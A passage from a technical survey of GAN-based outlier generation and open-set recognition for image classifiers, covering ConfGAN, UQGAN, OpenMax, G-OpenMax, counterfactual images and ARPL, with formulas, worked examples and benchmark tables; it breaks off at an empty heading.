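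The CIFAR-10 classifiers were weak even for their time, with roughly 80% accuracy compared with about 93% for the network Pereyra and colleagues trained on the same dataset in 2017. A classifier that mislabels one familiar image in five will often be unsure about familiar images, so the detector's confidence threshold must be low to accept them, which also lets many outliers through. The gains from joint training may therefore not carry over in full to a stronger classifier.

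## Generators that look for confident errors or surround each class

The boundary GAN of Lee and colleagues rewards its generator for samples that the classifier is unsure about, so training may never reach the worst mistakes, such as confidently labeling a deer as a car. ConfGAN, a 2018 design, trains the generator to find these confident mistakes. UQGAN, from 2022, keeps the generator near the data but surrounds each class with its own outliers.

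### ConfGAN reverses the generator's objective

Sricharan and Srivastava (2018), in *Building robust classifiers through generation of confident out of distribution examples*, train a generator to produce outliers on which the classifier is confident, and train the classifier to be unsure about them. With the classifier and discriminator held fixed, the boundary GAN's generator solves

$$\min_G \; +\beta \, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim P_G}[\mathrm{KL}(U \,\|\, P_\theta(\cdot|x))] + \mathbb{E}_{x \sim P_G}[\log(1 - D(x))],$$

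while ConfGAN's generator, in the same notation, solves

$$\min_G \; -\beta \, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim P_G}[\mathrm{KL}(U \,\|\, P_\theta(\cdot|x))] - \mathbb{E}_{x \sim P_G}[\log(1 - D(x))].$$

Both terms in the generator's objective change sign. The minus sign on the KL term rewards the generator for samples that get confident predictions, and the minus sign on the GAN term rewards it for samples that the discriminator classifies as generated. The discriminator still learns to separate real from generated samples, and the classifier still learns to give generated samples uniform predictions.

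The flip also changes which networks compete. The boundary GAN's generator competes only with the discriminator. ConfGAN's generator competes with the classifier instead, and both the generator and the discriminator are rewarded when generated samples are easy to recognise. If the classifier confidently labels deer as cars, the generator gets a high reward for producing a picture of a deer, and the classifier then learns to be unsure about it.

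### What keeps ConfGAN's samples near the data

Nothing in the objective keeps the generated samples close to the data. As in the boundary GAN, if the discriminator is optimal, the GAN terms don't distinguish between a sample just outside the data and one very far away. The choice then depends on the KL term, which may favour the distant sample. *UQGAN* (Oberdiek, Fink and Rottmann, 2022) cites a proof that networks built from ReLU units, a very common type, are highly confident far from their training data. For images, the limited range of pixel values restricts how far the generator can move from the data, but most images within that range look nothing like a photograph.

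The objective doesn't reliably keep samples off the data either. Suppose the classifier gives uniform predictions for everything except familiar images, which is the aim of the training. If the generator stays off the data, the GAN terms reach their maximum of 0 and the KL term is also 0. If the generator instead reproduces only the same 1% of the training distribution, the GAN terms fall by just 0.06, because the discriminator can still identify images that are a hundred times as common among generated samples as in the data. If the classifier gives these images predictions like (0.98, 0.01, 0.01), the KL term adds 1.98β. Copying therefore gives the objective a higher value for any β above about 0.03, and the classifier learns to be unsure about clear pictures of cars, although real networks may never find this solution.

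### Tests of ConfGAN

Sricharan and Srivastava tested ConfGAN on handwritten characters and natural images. Oberdiek and colleagues describe it as better than the boundary GAN at detecting outliers, but they don't include it in their own experiments comparing GAN-based methods, so those results don't show how large the improvement is.

### Surrounding each class separately

UQGAN, a GAN that quantifies uncertainty, has a generator that takes a class label and noise and produces out-of-class samples, which should lie just outside that class. An out-of-class sample for "car" may fall within the truck class, because it only has to be something other than a car.

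A small example shows how the three designs differ. Each input is a single number between −10 and 10, with cars between −3 and −1 and trucks between 1 and 3. In a classifier trained only on these labels, the logit for "truck" exceeds the logit for "car" by 2x at position x. With two classes, the uniformity penalty KL(U‖P) then equals ln cosh x. Dots mark where each design should place its samples.

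| | −10 | −3.5 | −3 to −1 | 0 | 1 to 3 | 3.5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | | | cars | | trucks | | |
| Probability of top class | over 99.9% | 99.9% | 88–99.8% | 50% | 88–99.8% | 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| Uniformity penalty | 9.3 | 2.8 | 0.4–2.3 | 0 | 0.4–2.3 | 2.8 | 9.3 |
| Boundary samples | | later | | ● | | later | |
| Confident errors (ConfGAN) | ● | | | | | | ● |
| Out-of-class samples for cars | | ● | | ● | allowed | | |
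| Out-of-class samples for trucks | | | allowed | ● | | ● | |

The boundary GAN first generates samples in the gap between the classes, the only place where this classifier is unsure. Nothing pushes its samples to the outer edges at ±3.5 until the classifier becomes unsure there too. ConfGAN moves directly to the ends of the range, where the penalty is highest. UQGAN should cover both sides of each class.

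### One output per class

A softmax classifier has to divide a probability of 1 among its classes. Oberdiek and colleagues replace it with one-vs-all classification, in which the network has a separate yes-or-no output for each class. They write C(i|x,y) for the probability that input x is in class y, and C(o|x,y) = 1 − C(i|x,y) for the probability that it is outside. All the outputs can be low at once, so a network with classes for cars, trucks and pedestrians can reject a deer from all three.

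For n equally common classes, a training image x of class y and a generated out-of-class sample x̃ for the same class, the classifier's loss is

$$-\log C(i|x,y) \;-\; \frac{\lambda_{\text{real}}}{n-1}\sum_{y' \neq y} \log C(o|x,y') \;-\; (1-\lambda_{\text{real}})\log C(o|\tilde{x},y).$$

For a picture of a car, the first term raises the car output and the second lowers the truck and pedestrian outputs. The third lowers the car output on the generated sample but does not constrain the other outputs, so a generated "non-car" that looks exactly like a truck does not impair truck recognition. The weight λ_real, which the group set to 0.6, balances real images of other classes against generated samples.

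A generated sample that looks exactly like a car would do some harm. If the generator copied the car class perfectly, the classifier's optimal output for the car class on real cars would be 1/(1 + 0.4), or 71%.

### The generator's loss

UQGAN first trains an autoencoder, a pair of networks that compresses an image into a short list of numbers, called a latent code, and reconstructs the image from it. The autoencoder is then frozen. The generator produces a latent code z̃ for a given class instead of pixels, and the decoder turns it into the image x̃ that the classifier sees. The codes have 32 numbers for MNIST and 128 for the harder datasets, so small networks are enough for the GAN. Working with codes also keeps the generator from producing pixel noise crafted to fool the classifier, but for the same reason the method doesn't protect against deliberate attacks of that kind.

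The generator minimises

$$-D(\tilde{z}|y) \;-\; \lambda_{\text{cl}} \log C(o|\tilde{x},y) \;+\; \lambda_R L_R.$$

D is a critic, the Wasserstein GAN's counterpart of a discriminator. It gives higher scores to codes that resemble real codes of class y, so the first term pulls the samples towards the class. The second term pushes them to where the classifier classifies them as outside the class, and the third spreads them out.

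The Wasserstein loss addresses a weakness of the boundary GAN, whose ideal loss does not depend on how far the generated samples are from the data. Suppose the generator shifts all its samples a distance d away from a class in one direction, and the classifier's out-of-class probability there is 1/(1 + e^(−d)). The earth mover's distance, which the critic estimates, is then d, and the generator does best where the out-of-class probability equals 1 − 1/λ_cl. This probability is 50% for λ_cl = 2, 75% for λ_cl = 4 and 87.5% for λ_cl = 8, which correspond to distances of 0, 1.1 and 1.9. The weight λ_cl therefore sets how far out the samples lie, whereas β in the ideal boundary GAN sets only how many samples leave the data. In the group's experiments, detection was best with λ_cl = 2 on MNIST and λ_cl = 4 on CIFAR-10. It got much worse at larger values, as expected if the samples had moved too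 far away.

### Spreading the samples around a class

The term L_R, which the researchers call a low-dimensional regulariser, stops the generated samples from gathering on one side of a real latent code. For each real code z of class y, it compares the directions of the vectors from z to the generated codes of that class. Each pair of vectors separated by an angle α adds a penalty of −log(α/π). The penalty is zero for opposite directions, 0.69 for right angles and 2.3 for vectors 18 degrees apart, and it grows without limit as the angle approaches zero. L_R averages this penalty over all pairs, all real codes and all classes.

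The pull-away term that Lee's group tried has a similar purpose, but it measures angles from the origin instead of from the data. It also squares the cosine of the angle between two samples, so samples in opposite directions incur the full penalty, as if they were identical. UQGAN's regulariser rewards samples on opposite sides of a real example, which is closer to what surrounding a class requires.

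On MNIST, setting λ_R to 32 produced visibly more varied digits and much better detection than using no regulariser. The effect was less clear on CIFAR-10, where the best values of λ_R were between 1 and 2. The group attributes this to the larger latent space. Random directions in 128 dimensions are already close to perpendicular, so the regulariser has less to correct, and surrounding a point in so many dimensions would take an enormous number of samples.

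### From class outputs to two kinds of uncertainty

UQGAN computes one score for doubt about which class is correct and another for doubt about whether any class is correct. It starts by correcting each output for the fact that any one class is rarer than all the others together:

$$\tilde{C}(i|x,y) = \frac{C(i|x,y)}{C(i|x,y) + (n-1)\,C(o|x,y)}.$$

For equally common classes, dividing each corrected output by their sum gives class probabilities p̂(y|x). The entropy of these probabilities measures doubt between classes. The OOD score is

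$$1 - \sum_y \tilde{C}(i|x,y)\,\hat{p}(y|x),$$

which is 1 minus the average of the corrected outputs, weighted by class probability. The table applies these formulas to made-up outputs for three classes.

| Input | Outputs for car, truck, pedestrian | Probability of "car" | Entropy | OOD score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary car | 0.98, 0.02, 0.01 | 98% | 0.09 | 5% |
| Vehicle halfway between car and truck | 0.67, 0.67, 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 50% |
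| Deer | 0.30, 0.02, 0.01 | 92% | 0.33 | 84% |

If the deer image must belong to one of the three classes, the classifier gives it a 92% probability of being a car, but its OOD score is high because even the car output is low.

The vehicle in the middle row shows that the two scores overlap. Oberdiek and colleagues prove that, with unlimited training data and no generated samples, p̂(y|x) converges to the true class probability. For equally common classes, the corrected outputs converge to the same values, so the OOD score becomes 1 minus the sum of the squared class probabilities. That quantity measures only ambiguity between classes, so anything the score captures about unfamiliar inputs must come from the generated samples or from how the network extrapolates. The researchers acknowledge that the proof excludes generated samples, and they rely on experiments to show that adding these samples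 does no harm.

### Results on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet

The group trained a small residual network on half the classes of each dataset and used the other half, plus several unrelated datasets, as test outliers. "Misclassification AUROC" measures how well a method separates its correct predictions from its wrong ones on familiar images. UQGAN uses the entropy to separate them. Dropout at test time means running the network 50 times with random units switched off and averaging the predictions.

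| Training data | Method | Accuracy | Misclassification AUROC | Calibration error | OOD AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 5 classes | Maximum softmax | 82.4% | 83.3% | 11.3% | 72.5% | 87.7% |
| | Boundary GAN | 83.6% | 85.1% | 9.3% | 73.3% | 85.0% |
| | Dropout only | 85.1% | 83.9% | 9.9% | 77.6% | 82.4% |
| | UQGAN | 87.3% | 84.7% | 10.4% | 86.5% | 45.8% |
| | UQGAN with dropout | 90.3% | 89.2% | 2.3% | 89.6% | 43.5% |
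| CIFAR-100, 50 classes | Maximum softmax | 56.1% | 80.7% | 19.1% | 67.7% | 88.4% |
| | Boundary GAN | 54.2% | 81.1% | 27.2% | 68.7% | 86.2% |
| | Dropout only | 59.9% | 82.6% | 21.9% | 67.8% | 89.4% |
| | UQGAN | 56.6% | 73.6% | 34.3% | 80.1% | 55.2% |
| | UQGAN with dropout | 64.5% | 80.4% | 10.9% | 80.8% | 58.1% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 100 classes | Maximum softmax | 36.1% | 78.6% | 26.0% | 61.5% | 92.5% |
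| | Boundary GAN | 36.1% | 78.7% | 35.5% | 60.0% | 94.5% |
| | Dropout only | 43.5% | 80.6% | 2.8% | 63.4% | 95.9% |
| | UQGAN | 34.3% | 71.9% | 48.9% | 79.3% | 47.2% |
| | UQGAN with dropout | 45.6% | 79.2% | 5.9% | 95.0% | 13.7% |

UQGAN detected far more outliers than the boundary GAN on all three datasets. In the closest comparison, with a one-vs-all classifier trained without generated samples, adding UQGAN's samples raised the calibration error on familiar images from 8.6% to 10.4% on CIFAR-10, from 23.9% to 34.3% on CIFAR-100 and from 11.6% to 48.9% on Tiny ImageNet. The paper's abstract, however, states that the samples don't significantly affect calibration. Dropout removed most of the increase. Accuracy on familiar images rose by 4 to 6 points on the two CIFAR sets and fell by about 1 point on Tiny ImageNet.

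The researchers also trained a separate model to sort CIFAR-10 test inputs into correct predictions, wrong predictions and outliers, using only each method's uncertainty scores. With UQGAN and dropout, it recognised 77% of the correct predictions, 42% of the wrong ones and 70% of the outliers. With the boundary GAN, the figures were 65%, 40% and 46%.

These experiments also retested the boundary GAN, which did poorly. It raised AUROC by about one point over maximum softmax on each CIFAR set and lowered it on Tiny ImageNet. It did better on MNIST, where its FPR95 of 7.7% was lower than maximum softmax's 9.7% and the 8.7% of UQGAN without dropout. The comparison may favour UQGAN, however, because Oberdiek's group studied how UQGAN's settings affected detection of the same outlier datasets used in the tests, and used settings at or near the best ones. For the other methods, the group used their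 authors' recommended settings.

### Where the gains come from

The pooled figures depend heavily on SVHN, a dataset of house numbers that makes up about 43% of the outliers in the CIFAR-10 test and half of those in the Tiny ImageNet test. The next table gives AUROC by outlier set for the CIFAR-10 classifiers. One of the sets, Fashion-MNIST, contains small pictures of clothing. The table also includes GEN, an earlier method that generates outliers from an autoencoder's latent codes too, but doesn't surround each class separately.

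| Test outliers | Maximum softmax | Boundary GAN | GEN | UQGAN | Dropout only | UQGAN with dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, other 5 classes | 64.5% | 65.6% | 65.6% | 65.9% | 63.5% | 71.3% |
| LSUN | 72.8% | 75.3% | 75.8% | 76.5% | 77.0% | 82.5% |
| SVHN | 71.0% | 73.6% | 98.4% | 98.5% | 76.7% | 98.9% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 73.9% | 74.5% | 72.4% | 78.8% | 81.9% | 84.8% |
| MNIST | 78.9% | 73.4% | 87.6% | 83.2% | 83.0% | 86.6% |

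Without dropout, UQGAN beat maximum softmax by 27 points on SVHN but by less than 2 on the unseen CIFAR-10 classes. Those classes are the nearest outliers, where tight shielding should help most. The pattern was stronger on Tiny ImageNet, where UQGAN scored 99.0% on SVHN but only 59.2% on the unseen classes and 55.5% on Fashion-MNIST. Maximum softmax scored 61.2% on Fashion-MNIST.

GEN did equally well on SVHN without class-wise shielding, so shielding probably doesn't explain the gain there. Oberdiek and colleagues attribute part of their method's performance to the autoencoder. Every generated image has passed through a decoder, which tends to blur fine detail, but the real training images have not. The classifier may therefore have learned to reject smooth images, which would help on SVHN because its enlarged digits are smoother than most photographs. Passing the real training images through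 the autoencoder as well would test this, because smoothness would no longer separate them from generated images.

Combining dropout with the generated samples worked better than using either alone. On the unseen CIFAR-10 classes, the combination reached 71.3%, while dropout alone scored slightly below maximum softmax. For the Tiny ImageNet classifier, adding dropout raised UQGAN's AUROC on Fashion-MNIST from 55.5% to 95.1%, although dropout alone reached only 56.3%. The paper doesn't explain this increase. On the unseen Tiny ImageNet classes, the combination reached 62.0%, only one point above dropout alone.

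## Synthetic unknown classes for open-set recognition

In open-set recognition, a classifier has to label inputs from the classes it knows and mark everything else as "unknown". The usual test is on classes hidden from the classifier during training. Several groups have used GANs to generate stand-ins for the unknown classes, but a later comparison found that better training of an ordinary classifier helped at least as much. On CIFAR-10, UQGAN's smallest improvement was on the five classes hidden from training.

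### Known and unknown classes

*A Survey on Open Set Recognition* (Mahdavi and Carvalho, 2021) distinguishes open-set recognition from the older idea of a classifier that declines to label ambiguous inputs, such as a vehicle halfway between a car and a truck. An open-set classifier should also reject inputs that belong to no known class, such as a deer.

For MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10, researchers usually train on six random classes and hold out the other four as unknowns. Tiny ImageNet is harder, with 20 known and 180 unknown classes. For CIFAR+10 and CIFAR+50, they train on four CIFAR-10 classes and take 10 or 50 unknown classes from CIFAR-100. Researchers repeat each test with five random choices of classes and average the AUROC.

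A common measure of difficulty is openness, $1 - \sqrt{K/M}$, where K of the M classes in the test are known. It is 23% when six of ten classes are known and 68% when 20 of 200 are. But *Open-Set Recognition* (Vaze, Han and colleagues, 2021) found that the number of unknown classes matters much less than their similarity to the known ones. In its ImageNet test, going from 1,000 to 10,000 random unknown classes lowered AUROC by about 0.6 points, while switching to unknown classes that resembled the known ones lowered it by 5 to 6.

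### OpenMax

OpenMax, the replacement for softmax from *Towards Open Set Deep Networks*, adds an "unknown" output to a classifier that has already finished training:

1. For each class, average the logits of the training images that the classifier labels correctly.
2. Measure how far each of these images lies from its class average, and fit a Weibull distribution, a standard model of extreme values, to the largest distances. The ImageNet experiments used the 20 largest.
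3. For a new image, measure the distance to the average of each top-scoring class. The Weibull distribution converts this distance into a probability that the image is an outlier for that class.
4. Move that share of the class's logit to a new "unknown" logit. Lower-ranked classes give up a smaller share.
5. Apply softmax to all K+1 logits. Reject the image if "unknown" comes first or if the top probability is below a threshold.

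(The formula printed in the paper makes the share shrink with distance, which would leave distant images untouched. This appears to be a slip, since the text describes the opposite.)

Suppose a deer gets logits of 4, 1 and 0 for car, truck and pedestrian, which softmax turns into a 93.6% probability of "car". If the deer's outlier probability is 0.9 for every class, and that full fraction of each logit is moved to "unknown", the logits fall to 0.4 for "car" and 0.1 for "truck". The "unknown" logit is 3.6 + 0.9 = 4.5, which gives "unknown" a probability of 96%. A real car with the same logits but an outlier probability of only 0.05 for "car" would still get a probability of about 90% for "car".

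OpenMax relies on unknown images having unusual patterns of logits. An unfamiliar species of shark may produce nearly the same pattern as a familiar one, and the OpenMax paper acknowledges that the method will often accept such images. On ImageNet, OpenMax improved the F-measure, which combines precision and recall, by about 4 points over a softmax threshold. However, half of the images to be rejected were artificial images built to fool a classifier, so the result doesn't measure performance on unknown classes alone.

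### Generative OpenMax

OpenMax derives its "unknown" logit from the known classes, without any examples of unknown ones. Ge, Demyanov and colleagues (2017), in *Generative OpenMax for Multi-Class Open Set Classification*, generate examples by mixing known classes. They assume that the unknown classes share features with the known ones, as a new letter shares strokes with familiar letters. The method, G-OpenMax for short, works as follows:

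1. **Train a conditional GAN.** Its generator takes random noise and a list of class weights. During training, one weight is 1 and the rest are 0, so the generator learns to draw each class on request.
2. **Ask for mixtures.** Draw all but one of the weights at random and set the last so that they add up to 1. A weight of 0.6 for "3" and 0.4 for "8" requests a symbol somewhere between the two digits.
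3. **Filter the results.** Treat the class with the largest weight as the correct label, run an ordinary K-class classifier on the image, and keep the image only if the classifier disagrees.
4. **Train a new classifier.** Use the known classes plus a reject class, K+1, that contains the remaining images.
5. **Recalibrate.** Fit the OpenMax distributions to all K+1 classes and adjust the new classifier's logits.

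The filter is a weak test of whether an image is unlike every known class. If the mixture of "3" and "8", weighted toward "3", produces a perfect "8", the classifier will label it "8". Because that label disagrees with the larger weight, the image enters the reject class, and the new classifier learns to reject a valid digit. The filter also discards a convincing new symbol if the classifier happens to label it "3".

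Ge and colleagues tested the method on MNIST and on HASYv2, a collection of handwritten symbols that they split into 60 known and 35 unknown classes. It had a higher F-measure than OpenMax on both. At the best threshold, it recognised nearly 10 percentage points more of the unknown images. On MNIST, even a plain softmax classifier with the reject class was competitive with OpenMax, so the generated images helped without recalibration. A generator trained only on the digits 2 to 7 produced shapes resembling 8 and 9, two of the hidden classes.

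The mixtures were worse on HASYv2, where training a generator on all 60 classes was so difficult that the group trained on 20 at a time. On ImageNet photographs, G-OpenMax brought no obvious improvement. Some mixtures had unrealistic colours and shapes, and others collapsed into a single known class. The group attributes this to photographs of very different objects sharing few features, so that mixing their classes does little more than blend pixels.

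### Counterfactual images

In *Open Set Learning with Counterfactual Images*, Neal, Olson and colleagues (2018) start from a real image and change it just enough that it no longer belongs to its class. The word "counterfactual" refers to a philosophical account that interprets what-if statements using the situation closest to reality in which the condition holds.

The method trains an autoencoder, with an encoder E and a generator G as its decoder, and adds a Wasserstein critic to reward realistic images. An ordinary K-class classifier C trains separately. With all of these networks fixed, gradient descent searches for the code

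$$z^* = \arg\min_z \; \|z - E(x)\|^2 + \log\Big(1 + \sum_{i=1}^{K} e^{C(G(z))_i}\Big),$$

where $C(G(z))_i$ is the logit for class i. The squared distance keeps the new code close to the original, and the logarithm falls as the logits of the known classes fall. After a fixed number of steps, the generator decodes the result and the image gets the label K+1. Neal's group made 6,400 such images for each experiment and trained a (K+1)-class classifier on them and the real images.

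The logarithm equals the cross-entropy loss for the label "unknown" if that class's logit is fixed at zero. The table compares this loss with the uniformity penalty from Lee and colleagues' boundary GAN.

| Logits for car, truck, pedestrian | Softmax probability of top class | Uniformity penalty | Logarithm term | Implied probability of "unknown" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 1, 0 | 93.6% | 1.30 | 4.08 | 1.7% |
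| 4, 4, 4 | 33.3% | 0 | 5.10 | 0.6% |
| 0, 0, 0 | 33.3% | 0 | 1.39 | 25% |
| −4, −7, −8 | 93.6% | 1.30 | 0.02 | 98.1% |

Unlike the uniformity penalty, the logarithm depends on the overall level of the logits, so it favours images that match no class over an image that matches all three equally well. But ordinary cross-entropy training doesn't determine this level, so the zero point for "unknown" is somewhat arbitrary.

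The search may also stop before the image leaves its class. Suppose only the car logit matters, and it starts at 4 and falls by 3 for each unit of distance in latent space. The two terms then balance at a distance of 1.05, where the car logit is still 0.85 and the implied probability of "unknown" is 30%. The new classifier would then learn to reject an image that may still look like a car. If the logit instead falls by 10 per unit, the search stops at a distance of 0.6, where the logit is −2 and the probability of "unknown" is 88%.

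This method keeps outliers near the data more simply than the boundary GAN does, because each search starts at a real image and is penalized for its distance from that image. The starting images come from the whole training set, so the results can't all gather in one place. But the method doesn't ensure that searches leave a class in different directions.

### Gains on hidden classes

Neal and colleagues compared four methods by AUROC. The G-OpenMax column shows results for their own version of that method, which mixes the latent codes of two real images and keeps a mixture if the classifier's top probability is below 50%. The numbers after ± are standard deviations over the five choices of known classes. The paper gives these standard deviations only for the first three datasets.

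| Dataset | Softmax | OpenMax | G-OpenMax | Counterfactual images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 97.8% ± 0.6 | 98.1% ± 0.5 | 98.4% ± 0.5 | 98.8% ± 0.4 |
| SVHN | 88.6% ± 1.4 | 89.4% ± 1.3 | 89.6% ± 1.7 | 91.0% ± 1.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 67.7% ± 3.8 | 69.5% ± 4.4 | 67.5% ± 4.4 | 69.9% ± 3.8 |
| CIFAR+10 | 81.6% | 81.7% | 82.7% | 83.8% |
| CIFAR+50 | 80.5% | 79.6% | 81.9% | 82.7% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 57.7% | 57.6% | 58.0% | 58.6% |

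Counterfactual images scored highest on every dataset, but often by a small margin. On CIFAR-10, they beat softmax by 2.2 points and OpenMax by 0.4, while results varied by about 4 points depending on the choice of classes. Some choices are harder for every method, so this spread alone doesn't rule out a real gain. Comparing the methods on each choice separately would show whether the gain is real, but the paper reports only averages. The gains on SVHN and MNIST are larger relative to the spread. On Tiny ImageNet, all four methods were only slightly better than guessing.

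G-OpenMax again helped on digits but did slightly worse than plain softmax on CIFAR-10. Its curves showed that it did reasonably well at thresholds with few false alarms, but worse than softmax and OpenMax at thresholds with many.

Learning about outliers may not account for all of the gain from counterfactual images. The new classifier started from the softmax classifier's weights and trained further, and its accuracy on the known CIFAR-10 classes rose from 80.1% to 82.1%. The detection score also subtracts the top known-class probability from the probability of "unknown", so it still depends partly on ordinary classifier confidence.

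### Reciprocal points and confusing samples

*Adversarial Reciprocal Points Learning for Open Set Recognition* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2021) introduces ARPL, which changes the classifier itself. The network learns a reciprocal point for each class, which represents everything outside that class. It classifies an image as a cat when the image's features lie far from the "non-cat" point.

If f(x) is the vector of m features for image x and $P_k$ is the reciprocal point of class k, the logit for class k is

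$$d_k = \frac{1}{m}\|f(x) - P_k\|^2 - f(x) \cdot P_k.$$

A class's value is large when the features are far from the point and lie in the opposite direction. An image with values of 9, 3 and 2 for car, truck and pedestrian gets a 99.7% probability of "car". A deer might get 3, 3 and 2. The detector uses the largest value as its score, so a threshold of 6 would accept the car and reject the deer.

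Cross-entropy alone would push the known classes outward without limit. A second loss, $\max(\frac{1}{m}\|f(x) - P_k\|^2 - R,\, 0)$, therefore penalises an image if its features are more than a learned margin R from its class's reciprocal point. The known classes should end up around the edge of a bounded region, leaving the middle for unknown inputs, which tend to produce weaker features.

This much of ARPL uses no synthetic outliers. Chen's group then adds "confusing samples" from a GAN whose generator maximises

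$$\log D(G(z)) + \beta H,$$

where D is the discriminator and H is, up to a constant factor, the entropy of a softmax over the sample's distances to the reciprocal points. The entropy is highest when all the distances are equal. The classifier also learns to raise this entropy on the samples, so it cooperates with the generator as in the boundary GAN. *On the link between generative semi-supervised learning and generative open-set recognition* (2023) describes the objective as pulling samples towards the reciprocal points. Strictly, the entropy rewards equal distances and not short ones, so distances of 2, 2 and 2 score no better than 20, 20 and 20.

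Training on real and generated images together caused problems with batch normalisation, which rescales a network's features by their average and spread within each batch. Chen and colleagues used separate averages and spreads for the generated images. They also added a training step on known images alone after each step with generated ones. The next table shows the effect for a 34-layer network trained on CIFAR-10, with CIFAR-100 as the near outliers and SVHN as the far ones.

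| Method | CIFAR-100: TNR | CIFAR-100: AUROC | SVHN: TNR | SVHN: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 31.9% | 86.3% | 32.1% | 90.6% |
| Boundary GAN | 35.8% | 87.8% | 34.7% | 92.2% |
| ARPL, no generated samples | 47.0% | 89.7% | 53.8% | 93.2% |
| With samples, shared statistics | 46.3% | 88.8% | 44.7% | 90.9% |
| With samples, no extra step | 46.7% | 89.7% | 71.0% | 95.6% |
| With samples, full method | 48.5% | 90.3% | 79.1% | 96.6% |

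The confusing samples raised the true negative rate by 25 points on SVHN but by only 1.5 on CIFAR-100. They were meant to resemble the known classes, yet they mostly helped with outliers that look very different from those classes. With shared statistics, they made detection worse than using no samples. The extra step also gives the classifier more training on known images, which could account for some of the final improvement.

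On the open-set tests, Chen's group raised ARPL's average AUROC on all six datasets by adding the generated samples, for example from 99.6% to 99.7% on MNIST, from 90.1% to 91.0% on CIFAR-10 and from 76.2% to 78.2% on Tiny ImageNet. These scores are far above those of counterfactual images, but ARPL already had most of that advantage without the samples.

### A better-trained ordinary classifier

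Vaze and colleagues asked how much of this progress came from better classifiers. Across several datasets and training methods, they found a correlation of 0.95 between accuracy on known classes and AUROC for detecting unknown ones. They also traced the commonly cited softmax scores to experiments by Neal and colleagues, whose public code trained each model for only 30 passes over the data.

On Tiny ImageNet, training for 100 passes without outliers raised the softmax score's AUROC from the published 57.7% to 68.9%. Longer training, stronger image augmentation, a better learning-rate schedule and label smoothing, also without outliers, brought AUROC to 83.0%, while accuracy on known classes rose from 64.3% to 84.2%.

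The final figure also uses a different score, the maximum logit. Softmax gives the same probabilities for logits of 4, 1 and 0 as for logits of −4, −7 and −8, but the maximum logit is 4 for the first set and −4 for the second. Vaze's group found that training makes the features of known classes grow much more than those of unknown classes. Softmax largely cancels out this difference, while the maximum logit preserves it. Like the softmax score, the maximum logit is post hoc.

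They then applied the improved training to the generative methods. For counterfactual images, they retrained only the final classifier and left the GAN stage unchanged.

| Dataset | Ordinary classifier, softmax | Ordinary classifier, maximum logit | Counterfactual images | ARPL with confusing samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.6% | 99.3% | 98.5% | 99.2% |
| SVHN | 96.0% | 97.1% | 89.9% | 96.8% |
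| CIFAR-10 | 90.1% | 93.6% | 87.2% | 93.9% |
| CIFAR+10 | 95.6% | 97.9% | 91.1% | 98.1% |
| CIFAR+50 | 94.0% | 96.5% | 90.3% | 96.7% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 82.7% | 83.0% | 62.6% | 82.5% |

Better training raised the CIFAR-10 score for counterfactual images by 17 points, compared with the 2.2 points that the images themselves had added in the original study. But the method now scored below the ordinary classifier on all six datasets, even with the softmax score. The gap on Tiny ImageNet was 20 points, large enough that the reject class may have interfered with training, and researchers still dispute whether such a class is a good design. ARPL with confusing samples and the maximum logit had averages only 0.03 points apart. The comparison leaves out OpenGAN, which uses real outliers to select its model.

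Later comparisons on the same network give mixed results for ARPL:

- Vaze and colleagues trained 50-layer networks on CIFAR-100. ARPL with confusing samples had a lower AUROC than an ordinary classifier with the maximum logit on all three outlier sets: 73.0% against 77.7% for CIFAR-10, 77.9% against 83.3% for SVHN and 67.6% against 73.5% for random noise.
- Wang, Vaze and Han (2024), in *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, used an 18-layer network and the maximum logit for both methods. ARPL with confusing samples averaged 92.3% on four small open-set tests, against 90.3% for cross-entropy. With all ten CIFAR-10 classes known, it also did slightly better on six other outlier datasets, at 95.1% against 94.4%, although its accuracy was lower, at 91.0% against 95.5%. Accuracy on known classes therefore doesn't explain every difference.

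The advantage disappeared on larger images and finer distinctions between classes. Wang and colleagues tested both methods on unknown ImageNet categories and on unfamiliar kinds of birds, cars and aircraft. ARPL averaged 82.1% and cross-entropy 84.1%. They list the ARPL result as including generated "confusing samples", but the bird scores match those Vaze's group had published for ARPL without these samples. Vaze's group had found that the full method required too much computation for these tests. After a week of training on four graphics cards, it scored slightly lower than ARPL without generated samples on the bird, car and aircraft datasets.

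## Tests of whether generated samples enclose the training data

The boundary GAN relies on the premise that a classifier that learns to be unsure at the edge of its training data will also be unsure about everything farther out. Lee and colleagues presented this as an intuition and supported it with plots from a small network. In 2019 a group at the University of Waterloo challenged it with a theorem about neural networks and a test on two-dimensional data. The group also found that the GAN's samples left parts of the edge uncovered, and proposed a different way to generate samples.

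### Why confidence grows far from the data

*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proved that a network built from ReLU units becomes almost certain of some class if an input moves far enough in almost any direction. A ReLU unit outputs its input if it is positive and zero otherwise.

A ReLU unit is linear except for one bend. A network of these units therefore divides the space of inputs into a finite number of flat-sided regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant. The proof follows an input x as a growing factor α multiplies it:

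1. Each region is convex, meaning that it contains the whole straight line between any two of its points. The path of αx therefore can't leave a region and come back. Since the number of regions is finite, the path must end up in one that stretches to infinity.
2. In that region, the logit of class k is $\alpha\, v_k \cdot x + a_k$, where the vector $v_k$ holds the slopes for class k and $a_k$ is a constant. The class with the largest $v_k \cdot x$ pulls ahead of the others by an amount that grows in proportion to α.
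3. Softmax depends only on the gaps between logits, so the probability of the leading class is

$$\frac{1}{1 + \sum_{l \neq k} e^{\alpha (v_l - v_k) \cdot x + a_l - a_k}},$$

which approaches 1 as α grows.

The theorem requires that no two classes have identical slopes in the same region. Hein's group finds it hard to imagine a normally trained network violating this condition unless its output is constant. Temperature scaling doesn't prevent the problem, because dividing the logits by a constant makes the gaps between them grow more slowly but still without limit.

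The Waterloo group applied this result to the confidence loss, which trains a classifier to give all classes equal probability on outliers. The probabilities can stay equal arbitrarily far from the data only if the classes have exactly the same slopes in every region that stretches to infinity. Training on samples near the data does little to make those slopes match.

### An example in one dimension

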